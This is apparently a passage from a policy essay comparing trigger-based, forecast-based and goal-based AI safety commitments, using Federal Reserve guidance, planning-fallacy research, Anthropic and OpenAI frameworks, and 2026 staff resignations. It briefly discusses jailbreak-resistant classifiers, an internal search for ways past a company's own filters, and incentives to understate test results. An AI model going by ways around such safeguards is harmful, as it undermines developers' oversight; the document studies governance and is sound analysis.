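The US Federal Reserve has tried both a date and a threshold. After the financial crisis, it held its main interest rate near zero and wanted people to know the rate would stay there. In August 2011 it gave a date, and that December it still expected exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013" (Federal Reserve, 2011). It later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*.

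In December 2012 the Fed replaced the date with a threshold. It expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent. Beckner reported that the Fed's inflation projection for one to two years ahead also had to be no higher than 2.5 percent, and longer-term inflation expectations had to remain stable. According to *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target* (Appelbaum, 2012), the Fed had never before published such a specific economic objective.

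Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, said the change did not affect when the Fed expected to raise rates. Under its forecast, both the date and the threshold implied a rate rise in 2015. But if unemployment fell faster than forecast, investors could work out from the threshold that a rise might come sooner, whereas with the date they had to wait for the Fed to announce a new date.

The forecast was wrong, but the threshold also had a problem. By February 2014 unemployment had fallen to 6.7 percent, partly because some people had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed, so the rate made the labour market look healthier than the Fed thought it was. In March the Fed dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. Unemployment fell below 6.5 percent in April, about a year earlier than the Fed had forecast, but the Fed did not raise rates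 until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 percent.

The Fed had not broken its promise, because it had said only that it would not raise rates before the threshold. The Washington Times (2012) reported that Bernanke called 6.5 percent a point at which the Fed would consider a rise. The Bank of England also adopted an unemployment threshold, of 7 percent, in August 2013. It expected unemployment to reach that level in 2016, but unemployment fell so quickly that the Bank replaced the threshold after six months.

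In 2013 Femia, Friedman and Sack found from surveys that bond dealers took the Fed's dates partly as a sign that the Fed would wait for lower unemployment before raising rates. In 2019 Michael Ehrmann and colleagues compared several countries and found that central banks' guidance generally made bond yields react less to economic news, as the banks wanted. But guidance that gave a date in the near future made yields react more.

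These studies give some support for stating conditions instead of near dates, but only as a way to communicate. They measured whether investors understood and believed the central bank, not whether it raised rates at the right time. An AI developer mainly needs to have its safeguards ready, and it can't do that by winning investors' confidence.

The Fed's experience is more useful as a warning about measurement. Unlike the date, which failed because the Fed misjudged the timing, the threshold failed because within 15 months the unemployment rate no longer meant what the Fed had assumed. This happened even though government statisticians outside the Fed publish the rate every month, using methods that economists have refined for decades. AI developers use newer tests and often write them themselves, so they should expect the scores to become misleading sooner.

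The inflation condition also contained a forecast. Changes in interest rates take a long time to affect prices, so a central bank that waited for high inflation would act too late. The developer with the 24-month security programme had the same problem and also dealt with it by forecasting.

### Sudden progress and irreversible harm

The simple model assumes steady progress, but developers train models in separate generations, and a new one can be much better than the last. Suppose the best existing model is 7 points below the dangerous level, one point short of the trigger, and its successor is 10 points better. The successor will already be 3 points past the dangerous level when it is first tested in full. Haasnoot and colleagues make the same point about water management, where an abrupt change is less likely to give a signal in time.

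Anthropic tried to deal with this in 2023 by promising to test large models partway through training. It also planned what to do if a model turned out to have passed the next safety level during training. The company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

A forecast is more useful when a jump in capability comes from training a much larger model, because the developer knows about the training months ahead and can prepare even if it can't predict the size of the jump. It gets no such notice of a jump that comes from an unexpected discovery. Neither a forecast nor a trigger then gives it time to build anything, so it has to keep each new model confined until testing is finished.

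Confinement protects people only from harm that the developer can still prevent. If the harm is small and reversible, the developer may not need a warning. The Carnegie Endowment paper says that if-then commitments suit dangers that are feasible and important to prevent, and that people may do better to notice and react to risks that build up through many small incidents. If a model gives slightly bad financial advice, for example, its developer can find the pattern in complaints and correct it, but a developer cannot learn about engineered pandemics that way.

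When the harm is irreversible, the developer should set the trigger further below the danger level and accept that it will sometimes act on a false alarm. A false alarm matters less if the developer can reverse its response. Anthropic could apply the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on a suspicion because it kept the option of removing them. A developer that pauses training for a year can resume it, but may never recover its lead.

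### Disagreement, and dangers nobody has listed

Triggers have a political advantage over forecasts, because people can accept the same trigger while disagreeing about when a dangerous capability will arrive. The Carnegie Endowment paper presents this as a main benefit. Someone who thinks the capability is imminent expects the commitment to produce safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than some tests.

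This compromise works for the three-month filter, because both people can wait and see. It fails for the 24-month security programme, because the work must be funded long before a test can settle the argument, so the person who thinks the danger is decades away has to pay for much more than tests. Triggers therefore let developers avoid arguing about forecasts only for safeguards they can build quickly.

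Neither method works for a danger that nobody has thought of. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive and had concentrated on the dangers it thought likely to arise first and could reasonably assess. This problem is somewhat smaller because many different dangers call for the same safeguards, as the Carnegie Endowment paper points out. Strong security for a model's weights, for example, would help against a thief whatever the thief wanted the model for.

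For unknown dangers, a date can be better than a trigger. Nobody can write a test for a danger they don't know about, but a company can schedule some of its staff to look for new ones every three months. Dutch planners do this with a grid of social, technological, economic, ecological and political changes, which they consider in turn so that they don't look only at the climate. When they saw signs that the sea might rise faster than in any of their scenarios, they commissioned more research instead of rushing to build, which was an affordable response to a signal they did not yet understand.

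### Using both

The best designs use a forecast to start work and a trigger to stop. OpenAI's original framework, as quoted in the notes to the Carnegie Endowment paper, required stronger security if its models reached "(or are forecasted to reach)" the High level of risk. The work had to be complete by the time a model reached that level, so a forecast could start the work, but the deadline depended on the models' actual capabilities.

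Google DeepMind's early framework dealt with the opposite situation, in which a model reaches a warning level before the safeguards are ready. The company would pause development or deployment, or add other measures, such as more precise tests. Better tests can be a sensible alternative to a pause if the developer is mainly unsure how close the danger is, but not if it already knows that the danger is close and the safeguard is two years away.

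Planners can also add an earlier signal to warn that the trigger is approaching. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, bases the signal on how often floods reach a certain height within a set period. The trigger then starts the change before the water does serious harm. For an AI developer, the signal could be a model passing an easy version of a dangerous task a few times in a hundred attempts.

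The developer in the earlier example is 40 points from danger and needs 24 months for its security programme. It thinks progress will most likely be one point a month, but that 1.5 is plausible. At the faster pace, the danger would arrive between months 26 and 27, so the developer should start in month 2. It can do the cheap design work first and the expensive construction later.

By month 12, the developer will have ten months of work done and a year of new measurements. If progress has been 1.5 points a month, the remaining 22 points will take a little under 15 months at that rate. It has 14 months of work left, so it should carry on at full speed. If progress has been half a point a month, it has 68 months left and can slow down, having spent money only on the cheap part of the work. In either case, it keeps the trigger, so it still has a point at which it must stop if both the forecast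 and the new measurements are wrong.

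## What does each kind of commitment encourage people inside a company to do?

An if-then commitment encourages people to finish difficult safeguards. But it also encourages them to conclude that their models haven't crossed the next threshold if crossing it would mean a pause. Forecast-based plans encourage people to start early and set optimistic dates. When a company picks goals because it can reach them, its staff can be more candid about falling short, but they can also aim low. The evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from one company, Anthropic.

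Karnofsky has given the fullest account. He has advised on Anthropic's policy since about a year after it began, so he saw a lot of this directly. But he works for the company, is married to its president, and led the rewrite that his account defends. That gives him a reason to stress the old policy's faults, although he credits it with some successes.

### A requirement that got work done

A forcing function is a public goal or requirement that makes an organisation prioritise work it would otherwise put off. In 2023, Karnofsky and METR wanted if-then commitments to have this effect. They reasoned that a company would try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly linked with safety, even if the standard was not ironclad.

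Karnofsky believes that the ASL-3 requirement worked this way. He doubts that Anthropic would have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on weapons questions without a policy very like the one it had. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required that resistance. The many other teams involved had their own managers and opinions about what was dangerous.

It is difficult to get several teams to all do their part. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are six teams and each has an 80 percent chance of doing its part if left alone. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six do it is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. If a clear instruction from the top raises each team's chance to 95 percent, the chance that all six do it rises to about 74 percent.

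At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, took part in decisions across the company and met regularly with the departments involved. Staff knew that leadership had publicly backed the goal. Anyone whose decision endangered it could expect objections, and perhaps a complaint to someone more senior.

Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on how it met the ASL-3 standard. To write it, staff had to collect information from across the company, and they learned where the safeguards were weakest. Since then, when someone has proposed changing the classifiers or exempting a customer from them, colleagues have often pointed out that the next update to the report would have to explain why. People could still make the change, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish.

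This is good evidence that the requirement changed what people did, but weaker evidence that they did the right things. Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few subjects deserved so much effort, and concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful instead. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work faster, but concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data could leave its computers. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

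Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic to achieve in the time available. Others thought it excluded such theft, and he believes the company would probably have met that easier version even without the limits on data. A team in this position can work hard on the measure everyone associates with the standard without knowing whether the standard requires it.

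Karnofsky expects that people carrying out a requirement are more likely to try to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose when it seems unreasonable to them. He calls this "goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

### When the next threshold means a pause

Staff prepared for ASL-4 with much less urgency, although Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. The goals were daunting and abstract. As Karnofsky describes it, staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Slow progress in AI or a pause required by regulation might have given them more time.

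The prospect of a pause also affected how people assessed the risk. Karnofsky says everyone knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could be extremely damaging to the company. He saw little public benefit in doing so, since the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

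Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for the rewrite. The admission is more believable because it is awkward for a company to make, but it also supported dropping the pause, which Anthropic wanted to do.

People can give in to this sort of pressure without lying. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the file from a real lawsuit over a road accident. One played the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. They also predicted what a judge would award, and could earn money for being accurate. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When participants learned their roles afterwards, only 6 percent of pairs failed, and the two sides' predictions were much closer together. People who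 already knew which side they were on read the same facts in their own favour.

A developer's staff have a stake in the test results they read, which may bias their interpretation. This is another reason to set the score for crossing a threshold before anyone knows which score would suit the company.

A company that expects to dislike a rule also has reason to define it late or vaguely. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it had left open in 2023. thezvi lists slow preparation for ASL-4 among the policy's failures, along with requirements that changed somewhat when they became inconvenient. Ignorance could also explain the vagueness. Karnofsky argues that a detailed list of safeguards makes sense only when people understand the danger fairly well, which was roughly true for ASL-3 and much less so for what came after. An outsider can't tell from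 a vague standard whether its drafters didn't know enough to be specific or preferred not to be.

### When would a company declare a threshold crossed?

Suppose a company privately believes that its model has crossed a threshold. If it declares this, it bears a cost C in delays, extra safeguards and lost sales. If it stays silent, there is a probability q that outsiders find out, and it then suffers a penalty P in fines, lost trust and departing staff. A company that cares about nothing else will declare if

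q × P > C

Suppose the penalty is 40 and the company loses 10 by declaring. If the chance of exposure is 50 percent, the expected penalty for silence is 0.5 × 40, or 20, so the company declares. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected penalty is only 4, so the company stays silent. At 25 percent, the company expects to lose 10 either way.

Ambiguous tests lower the chance of exposure. Suppose outsiders have a 60 percent chance of seeing the company's results. Results from a clear test would reveal the company's error five times out of six, which gives the 50 percent chance of exposure above. Results from an ambiguous test would reveal it only one time in six, which lowers the chance to 10 percent. The company can then keep quiet even though outsiders are just as likely to see the evidence.

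Here are some remedies, starting from the case where the company stays silent. The numbers are again invented.

| Remedy | Chance of exposure | Penalty | Cost of declaring | Expected cost of silence | Does the company declare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40 | 10 | 4 | No |
| Outside testers, with pass marks fixed beforehand | 30% | 40 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| Heavier fines | 10% | 120 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
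| Safeguards built early | 10% | 40 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| A public report in place of a pause | 10% | 40 | 2 | 4 | Yes |

Several existing arrangements make exposure more likely. Williams and Freund describe an anonymous channel for Anthropic's staff to report possible violations, and a yearly third-party check on whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic also shares the unredacted Risk Reports with a large group of its own employees, so more people can notice a false statement. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act proposed in Congress would require reports on models, serious incidents and the risks of models that companies use internally.

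Putting the burden of proof on the company can also help. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so outsiders could establish a breach of the policy without proving that the model was dangerous. Under such a rule, ambiguous results make silence riskier for the company, because they are evidence that it should have acted.

Heavier penalties can make a company less likely to disclose a danger. If it suffers only when outsiders find proof that it knew, its staff may avoid running the decisive test or writing down the result, which further lowers the chance of exposure. The penalty also has to be for hiding the problem. Suppose the public would punish the company by another 15 for having a dangerous model, whether it declared the danger or was caught hiding it. The company would then lose 25 instead of 10 by declaring, and 55 instead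 of 40 if exposed. At a 40 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss from silence rises from 16 to 22. The company would have declared before, because 16 is more than 10, but now it keeps quiet, because 22 is less than 25.

The approaches in the last two rows of the table both make it easier for a company to admit that a model is dangerous, but they differ in their effect on safety. A company that builds its safeguards early is already protected when it admits the danger, while one that replaces the pause with a report can admit it and carry on without that protection. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite made candour easier mainly in the second way, although the company kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had.

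The model fits OpenAI's decision to slow Astra reasonably well. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that the company had created its framework to make this kind of decision. OpenAI slowed Astra under heavy commercial pressure, which is the best evidence against the idea that companies will always find their models to be below the line. But outsiders were already watching OpenAI closely after the Hugging Face incident, and its engineers had started on the safeguards, so the chance of exposure was probably high, and declaring the model over the line probably set the company back less than usual. Honest staff would have made the same decision, so we can't tell from this case how much the incentives mattered.

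OpenAI has since reorganized how it assesses catastrophic risks, which could affect the next such decision. According to The Next Web, it split up the team that did this and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cyberattacks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and specialists may judge their own subjects better. But no single team now sees all of the risks together, whereas Karnofsky, in his account of ASL-3, gives much of the credit to an officer who dealt with many departments.

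The model leaves out conscience, which is easy to add. If people at the company value honesty at h, the company declares when q × P + h > C. At a 10 percent chance of exposure, an h of 7 is enough, since 4 + 7 is more than 10. But if declaring would mean a pause that raised C to 100, the same people would stay silent. Years of honest behavior while C is low are therefore not much evidence of what a company will do when C is high.

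### Early starts and optimistic dates

A forecast gives people a reason to start work on safeguards before any test requires them, as Anthropic did for ASL-3. A date also makes it obvious when a team is late, unlike a condition such as "before the model is dangerous".

But people are bad at setting dates for their own work. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go smoothly despite knowing that similar projects ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested it in 1994 with university students finishing a thesis. On average the students expected to need 34 days, and they took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they estimated 49 days on average.

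Kahneman had made the same mistake while working on a school course about decision-making. Each team member estimated how long it would take to finish, and all the answers fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked an expert on the team how long similar groups had taken. The expert, who had also estimated 30 months or less, said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

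The expert knew the record but did not use it when making the estimate, so a developer's staff could make the same mistake even if they had records of similar projects.

Incentives make the optimism worse. In a 1997 study, Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald offered some people money for finishing a task quickly. Those people predicted faster times than people without the offer, but did not actually work much faster. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 258 large transport projects. Planners had underestimated the cost in nearly nine out of ten, and the average project cost 28 percent more than planned. The errors had not shrunk in 70 years, although honest planners would presumably have learned from them. The researchers concluded that promoters often gave low estimates deliberately, to get their projects approved.

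People inside an AI company face similar temptations. Suppose the company will fund an 18-month safeguard project only if it expects the danger within 18 months. The head of the safety team is more likely to get the money by forecasting 15 months, and the head of a product team can keep their engineers by forecasting 24. Both may believe their forecasts, but each has a reason not to look too hard for evidence against their own. The company could record everyone's forecasts and check them later, so that people who skew them lose influence.

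Evidence from AI companies is thin, because they rarely publish their internal schedules. OpenAI's Superalignment programme is the most prominent failure. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team received around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power instead of the promised 20 percent, and on the oldest hardware. If that is right, the programme's four-year deadline did not protect the team's budget, because it was so far away that giving the team's chips to other work in any given month would not make anyone visibly miss it.

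In 2026, Anthropic postponed its mock research environment but finished its search for ways past its own filters ahead of schedule. The planning fallacy would not predict the early finish. Anthropic had checked that its goals were doable and set dates less than a year away for most of them, which may have helped.

A forecast can also give people a reason to put off safety work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make future models safe. If they do, some safety work will be easier later. But anyone who expects this has a reason to keep building more powerful models now, and if the forecast is wrong, the company will have the powerful models without the safety work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed this hope in September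 2026, but he also called a race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

Publicity may affect forecasts too. Huamani (2026) notes in *'Gambling with our lives'* that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about the dangers of their technology partly to make their products seem all-powerful. The suspicion has more force when a company is selling shares. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI for one above $1 trillion. At those prices, investors are paying for what they expect future models to do, so a forecast of rapid progress is good for business even when it is also a warning.

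This complicates the model of declaring, because a company might gain from announcing that its models are about to reach a threshold, provided it does not have to stop. Anthropic made its November declaration about AI research in a share prospectus. Companies have to disclose material risks to investors, so it also had a legal reason to make the declaration. No public evidence shows that marketing affected the decision.

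### Goals a company can reach

Karnofsky concluded from the ASL-3 and ASL-4 experiences that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a faster time by trying for a personal record than by trying for a world record.

Research on goals mostly supports this. Over several decades, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people generally do better with specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. The benefit disappears when the goal is beyond their ability or they are no longer committed to it, which sounds much like Karnofsky's description of ASL-4.

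Achievable goals should also make it easier for staff to be candid. Karnofsky expects them to be more honest in the new Risk Reports because they only have to describe the risk, and no longer have to argue that each model is below a threshold or that its safeguards meet a fixed standard. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had had an eleven-month gap. This is consistent with Karnofsky's expectation, though one disclosure can't show that Anthropic would have hidden the gap under the old policy.

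A company that sets its own goals can make them easy. Williams and Freund's main criticism of the new arrangements is that Anthropic chooses the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The Risk Reports need outside review only under narrow conditions. They write that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework" until that changes.

Even a well-chosen goal gives people a reason to exaggerate their results. In 2004 Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma had participants make words from sets of letters and check their own work. Participants with specific targets overstated their results more often than those asked only to do their best, and were most likely to do so when they had narrowly missed the target. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly" achieved its goal for a mock research environment despite doing little on physical security. It disclosed the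 shortfall, but a stricter grader might have called the goal only partly achieved.

Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy's text requires the Roadmap or the Risk Reports to be good. He thinks outsiders can judge the documents, and that if several companies publish them, each will feel pressure to match the best. This would work better if more companies published such documents. When Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026, no other frontier developer was explaining its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

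He also defends the delay in requiring outside review, because a reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could then criticise the company in public, while the company could not easily answer without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are scarce, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may donate to them. Anthropic is trying outside review before its policy requires it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help such organisations develop by committing to work with them, which would show demand.

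The largest disagreement is over whether people will work as hard without the threat of a pause. thezvi worries about losing that pressure. Karnofsky doubts that the threat was the main reason the old policy worked. He thinks it worked because everyone knew the leadership had publicly backed a goal, and that people will still want to avoid embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews, though he calls the matter an open question. The filter goal shows that Anthropic can finish a useful project without such a threat, but that project did not require it to give up much. A goal that conflicted with a major release would be a better test.

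Karnofsky's defence also depends on who works at the company. He doesn't think a policy can be written tightly enough to improve a company where nobody cares about safety, because people don't yet understand the risks well enough to specify what the company should do. If so, all three kinds of commitment rely on employees who take them seriously, so it matters when those employees leave.

### What departing staff said in 2026

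Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February, two weeks before the company published its new policy. Sharma gave no specific reason in the resignation letter, but described having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, was more direct. When he left in September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out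 that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

On this account, Anthropic's staff were acting on a forecast about their rivals. The forecast encouraged them to continue regardless of what their own tests found, and an if-then commitment does little to prevent this if the company can revise it. Coxon told Axios that people under pressure to race have to cut corners. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reports that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. In effectuation's terms, he committed a stake, which makes it easier to believe that he was sincere, though not necessarily that his judgement was sound.

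Two people who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, agreed that the company earnestly believes AI could kill everyone. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its research teams, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. So the concern was not limited to people who resigned.

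Neither company immediately answered Huamani's request for comment on Coxon's resignation. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Nolan writes that executives at both companies have denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Both companies had paused some training that summer, which suggests that the two do sometimes conflict. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

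The departure most relevant to if-then commitments was David Robinson's. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He left in October after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint as one about the company's culture, not a missing rule. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

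According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the stakes of the inevitable failures grow as the technology becomes more capable. This is also a good criticism of careless effectuation. Trial and error suits the cook because she loses only a few lunches with each error. People who have succeeded by experimenting may keep doing it after the possible losses have become too large to accept, because their experience so far will have given them no reason to stop. Robinson wants AI companies to work like airlines and nuclear plants, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

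None of these people compared triggers, forecasts and achievable goals, so their testimony is better evidence of the pressure that every commitment faces than of which kind withstands it best. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to carry on or to call for different conditions. If the most worried researchers leave, they may alert the public, but they will no longer be present when someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

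## Can a developer hold itself to either kind of commitment?

A developer can usually keep a safety promise that requires little sacrifice, but it probably can't hold itself to a long pause that would mainly help its rivals. A plan with dates is no more binding, because the company can change the dates. American state laws now require the largest developers to follow their own published frameworks, but the developers still decide what those frameworks require. Promises that depend on what rivals do are easier to keep, as long as each company can tell what the others are doing.

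### Why a good promise can be a bad one to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem now called time inconsistency. The best plan to announce may no longer be the best plan to follow when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want anyone to build houses. It could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. Suppose the houses would be worth 5 to their owners, the defences would cost 20, and a flood without them would do 50 in damage. If people believed the announcement, they wouldn't build. But once the houses are there, the government does better to spend 20 on defences than to accept 50 in damage. The builders can work this out in advance, so they build, and society ends up 15 worse off.

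Suppose a developer promises to pause if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The promise is worth 30 units to the developer because it attracts safety-minded researchers and earns governments' trust. The developer expects a 20 percent chance of having to pause, and a pause would mean a loss of 100 units in customers and lead over competitors. The promise is worth making because its expected value is 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10.

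When the time comes to pause, the company already has the 30 it gained from the promise. It would lose 100 by pausing and perhaps 40 in trust and staff by breaking the promise, so it breaks the promise. It knew from the start that it had a one in five chance of facing this choice. If researchers and governments foresee this, they won't believe the promise, and the company will never get the 30.

A law could solve this by making the company lose more than 100 if it breaks the promise. Rivals could also solve it by pausing too, which might reduce the company's loss from a pause to 20. These figures leave out the public benefit of the pause, which a conscientious company would count, but that benefit may be small if rivals don't pause.

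A forecast-based plan can fail less visibly. OpenAI's Superalignment team could lose its promised computing power month by month without anyone announcing a breach. A company can also revise its forecast and delay the safeguard, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the new forecast is better or just an excuse for the delay.

Kydland and Prescott wanted economic rules to be slow to change. They suggested that new rules take effect only after a two-year delay, which would keep people from rewriting a rule to escape the decision in front of them. Anthropic's current policy has no such delay, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic could promise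 six months' notice before weakening a safeguard and remain free to strengthen one immediately. The notice period would do little harm in most years, but if a safeguard turned out to be useless and expensive, the company would have to keep it for another six months.

### Escape clauses

When METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, it suggested that a developer could reserve the right to continue its work if other companies' work posed unacceptably high risks and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using this right and that its own work was no longer safe.

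Declaring an emergency was meant to be an embarrassing way out of the commitment. Karnofsky now thinks the wording assumed too much about how clearly tests would reveal danger. A company that merely can't rule out a danger has trouble declaring an emergency.

Anthropic's first policy had a narrow clause, which Williams and Freund trace in a footnote. It applied in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was probably imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. The October 2024 version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government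 to act.

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own provision, under which it may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

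These clauses are if-then commitments, with a rival's conduct as the trigger. A developer knows much less about a rival's models than about its own, so the test is even harder to apply. OpenAI has to confirm something that has already happened. Anthropic's 2024 clause could also apply if Anthropic forecast that a rival was about to cross the line. That would give the company more time to respond but make the clause easier to abuse.

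OpenAI's last condition only weakly limits how far standards can fall. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. If every other company had the same clause, they could all drop to about 4, and the least careful developer would determine the level for everyone.

No frontier developer appears to have publicly invoked an escape clause. Companies have instead changed their policies, which they can do without declaring an emergency, and they can also change which dangers a policy covers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI's April revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other rules.

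### The pause that Anthropic dropped

When Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, the argument was mostly about what the company had promised in the first place.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to Habryka, some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

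thezvi reprints older comments in which Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were "very clear", and accused the sceptic of not having read the policy. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 it had fallen to about zero.

Hubinger replied that he had been describing where the policy's lines were, and had not meant that Anthropic could never move them. He said he had always been clear that the plan depended on governments turning such policies into regulation. He now thought this extremely unlikely, so the company was relying on transparency instead.

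Karnofsky replied similarly, saying that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. In 2023 he had wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out measures that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He pointed out that his writing on if-then commitments generally discussed escape clauses. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression of a binding, unilateral promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

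This is a good account of what the drafters intended, but it doesn't address what other employees told people. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent with him personally, but complained that nobody else had told him the commitment depended on rivals adopting similar policies. Other critics said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specific examples.

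The new policy also does more than spell out the old exception, because Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold before its rivals do. As thezvi points out, the 2024 clause covered cases where a rival had reached one first or was about to.

The two sides disagreed less about what Anthropic should do next. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but wanted it held accountable for breaking a promise. thezvi also preferred an open retreat to a quiet one just before a release. In the earlier example, this accountability corresponds to the 40 that a company loses by breaking its word. If critics waived it whenever breaking a promise seemed sensible, people would have little reason to trust any developer's next promise.

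Anthropic could reply that it changed its plans because it learned that it was wrong, as a company should. Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, said the company had misjudged how promising the environment for policy and coordination would be by this point. The weakness of regulation may have been a surprise, but pressure from rivals had been foreseen, since both METR's proposal and Anthropic's own first policy already had clauses about reckless rivals in 2023. Sceptics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky had also predicted that the policy would prove empty.

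Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, thought Anthropic had three options:

1. It could keep the commitment and actually pause, which would mean falling behind.
2. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when necessary. It would then have a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.
3. It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

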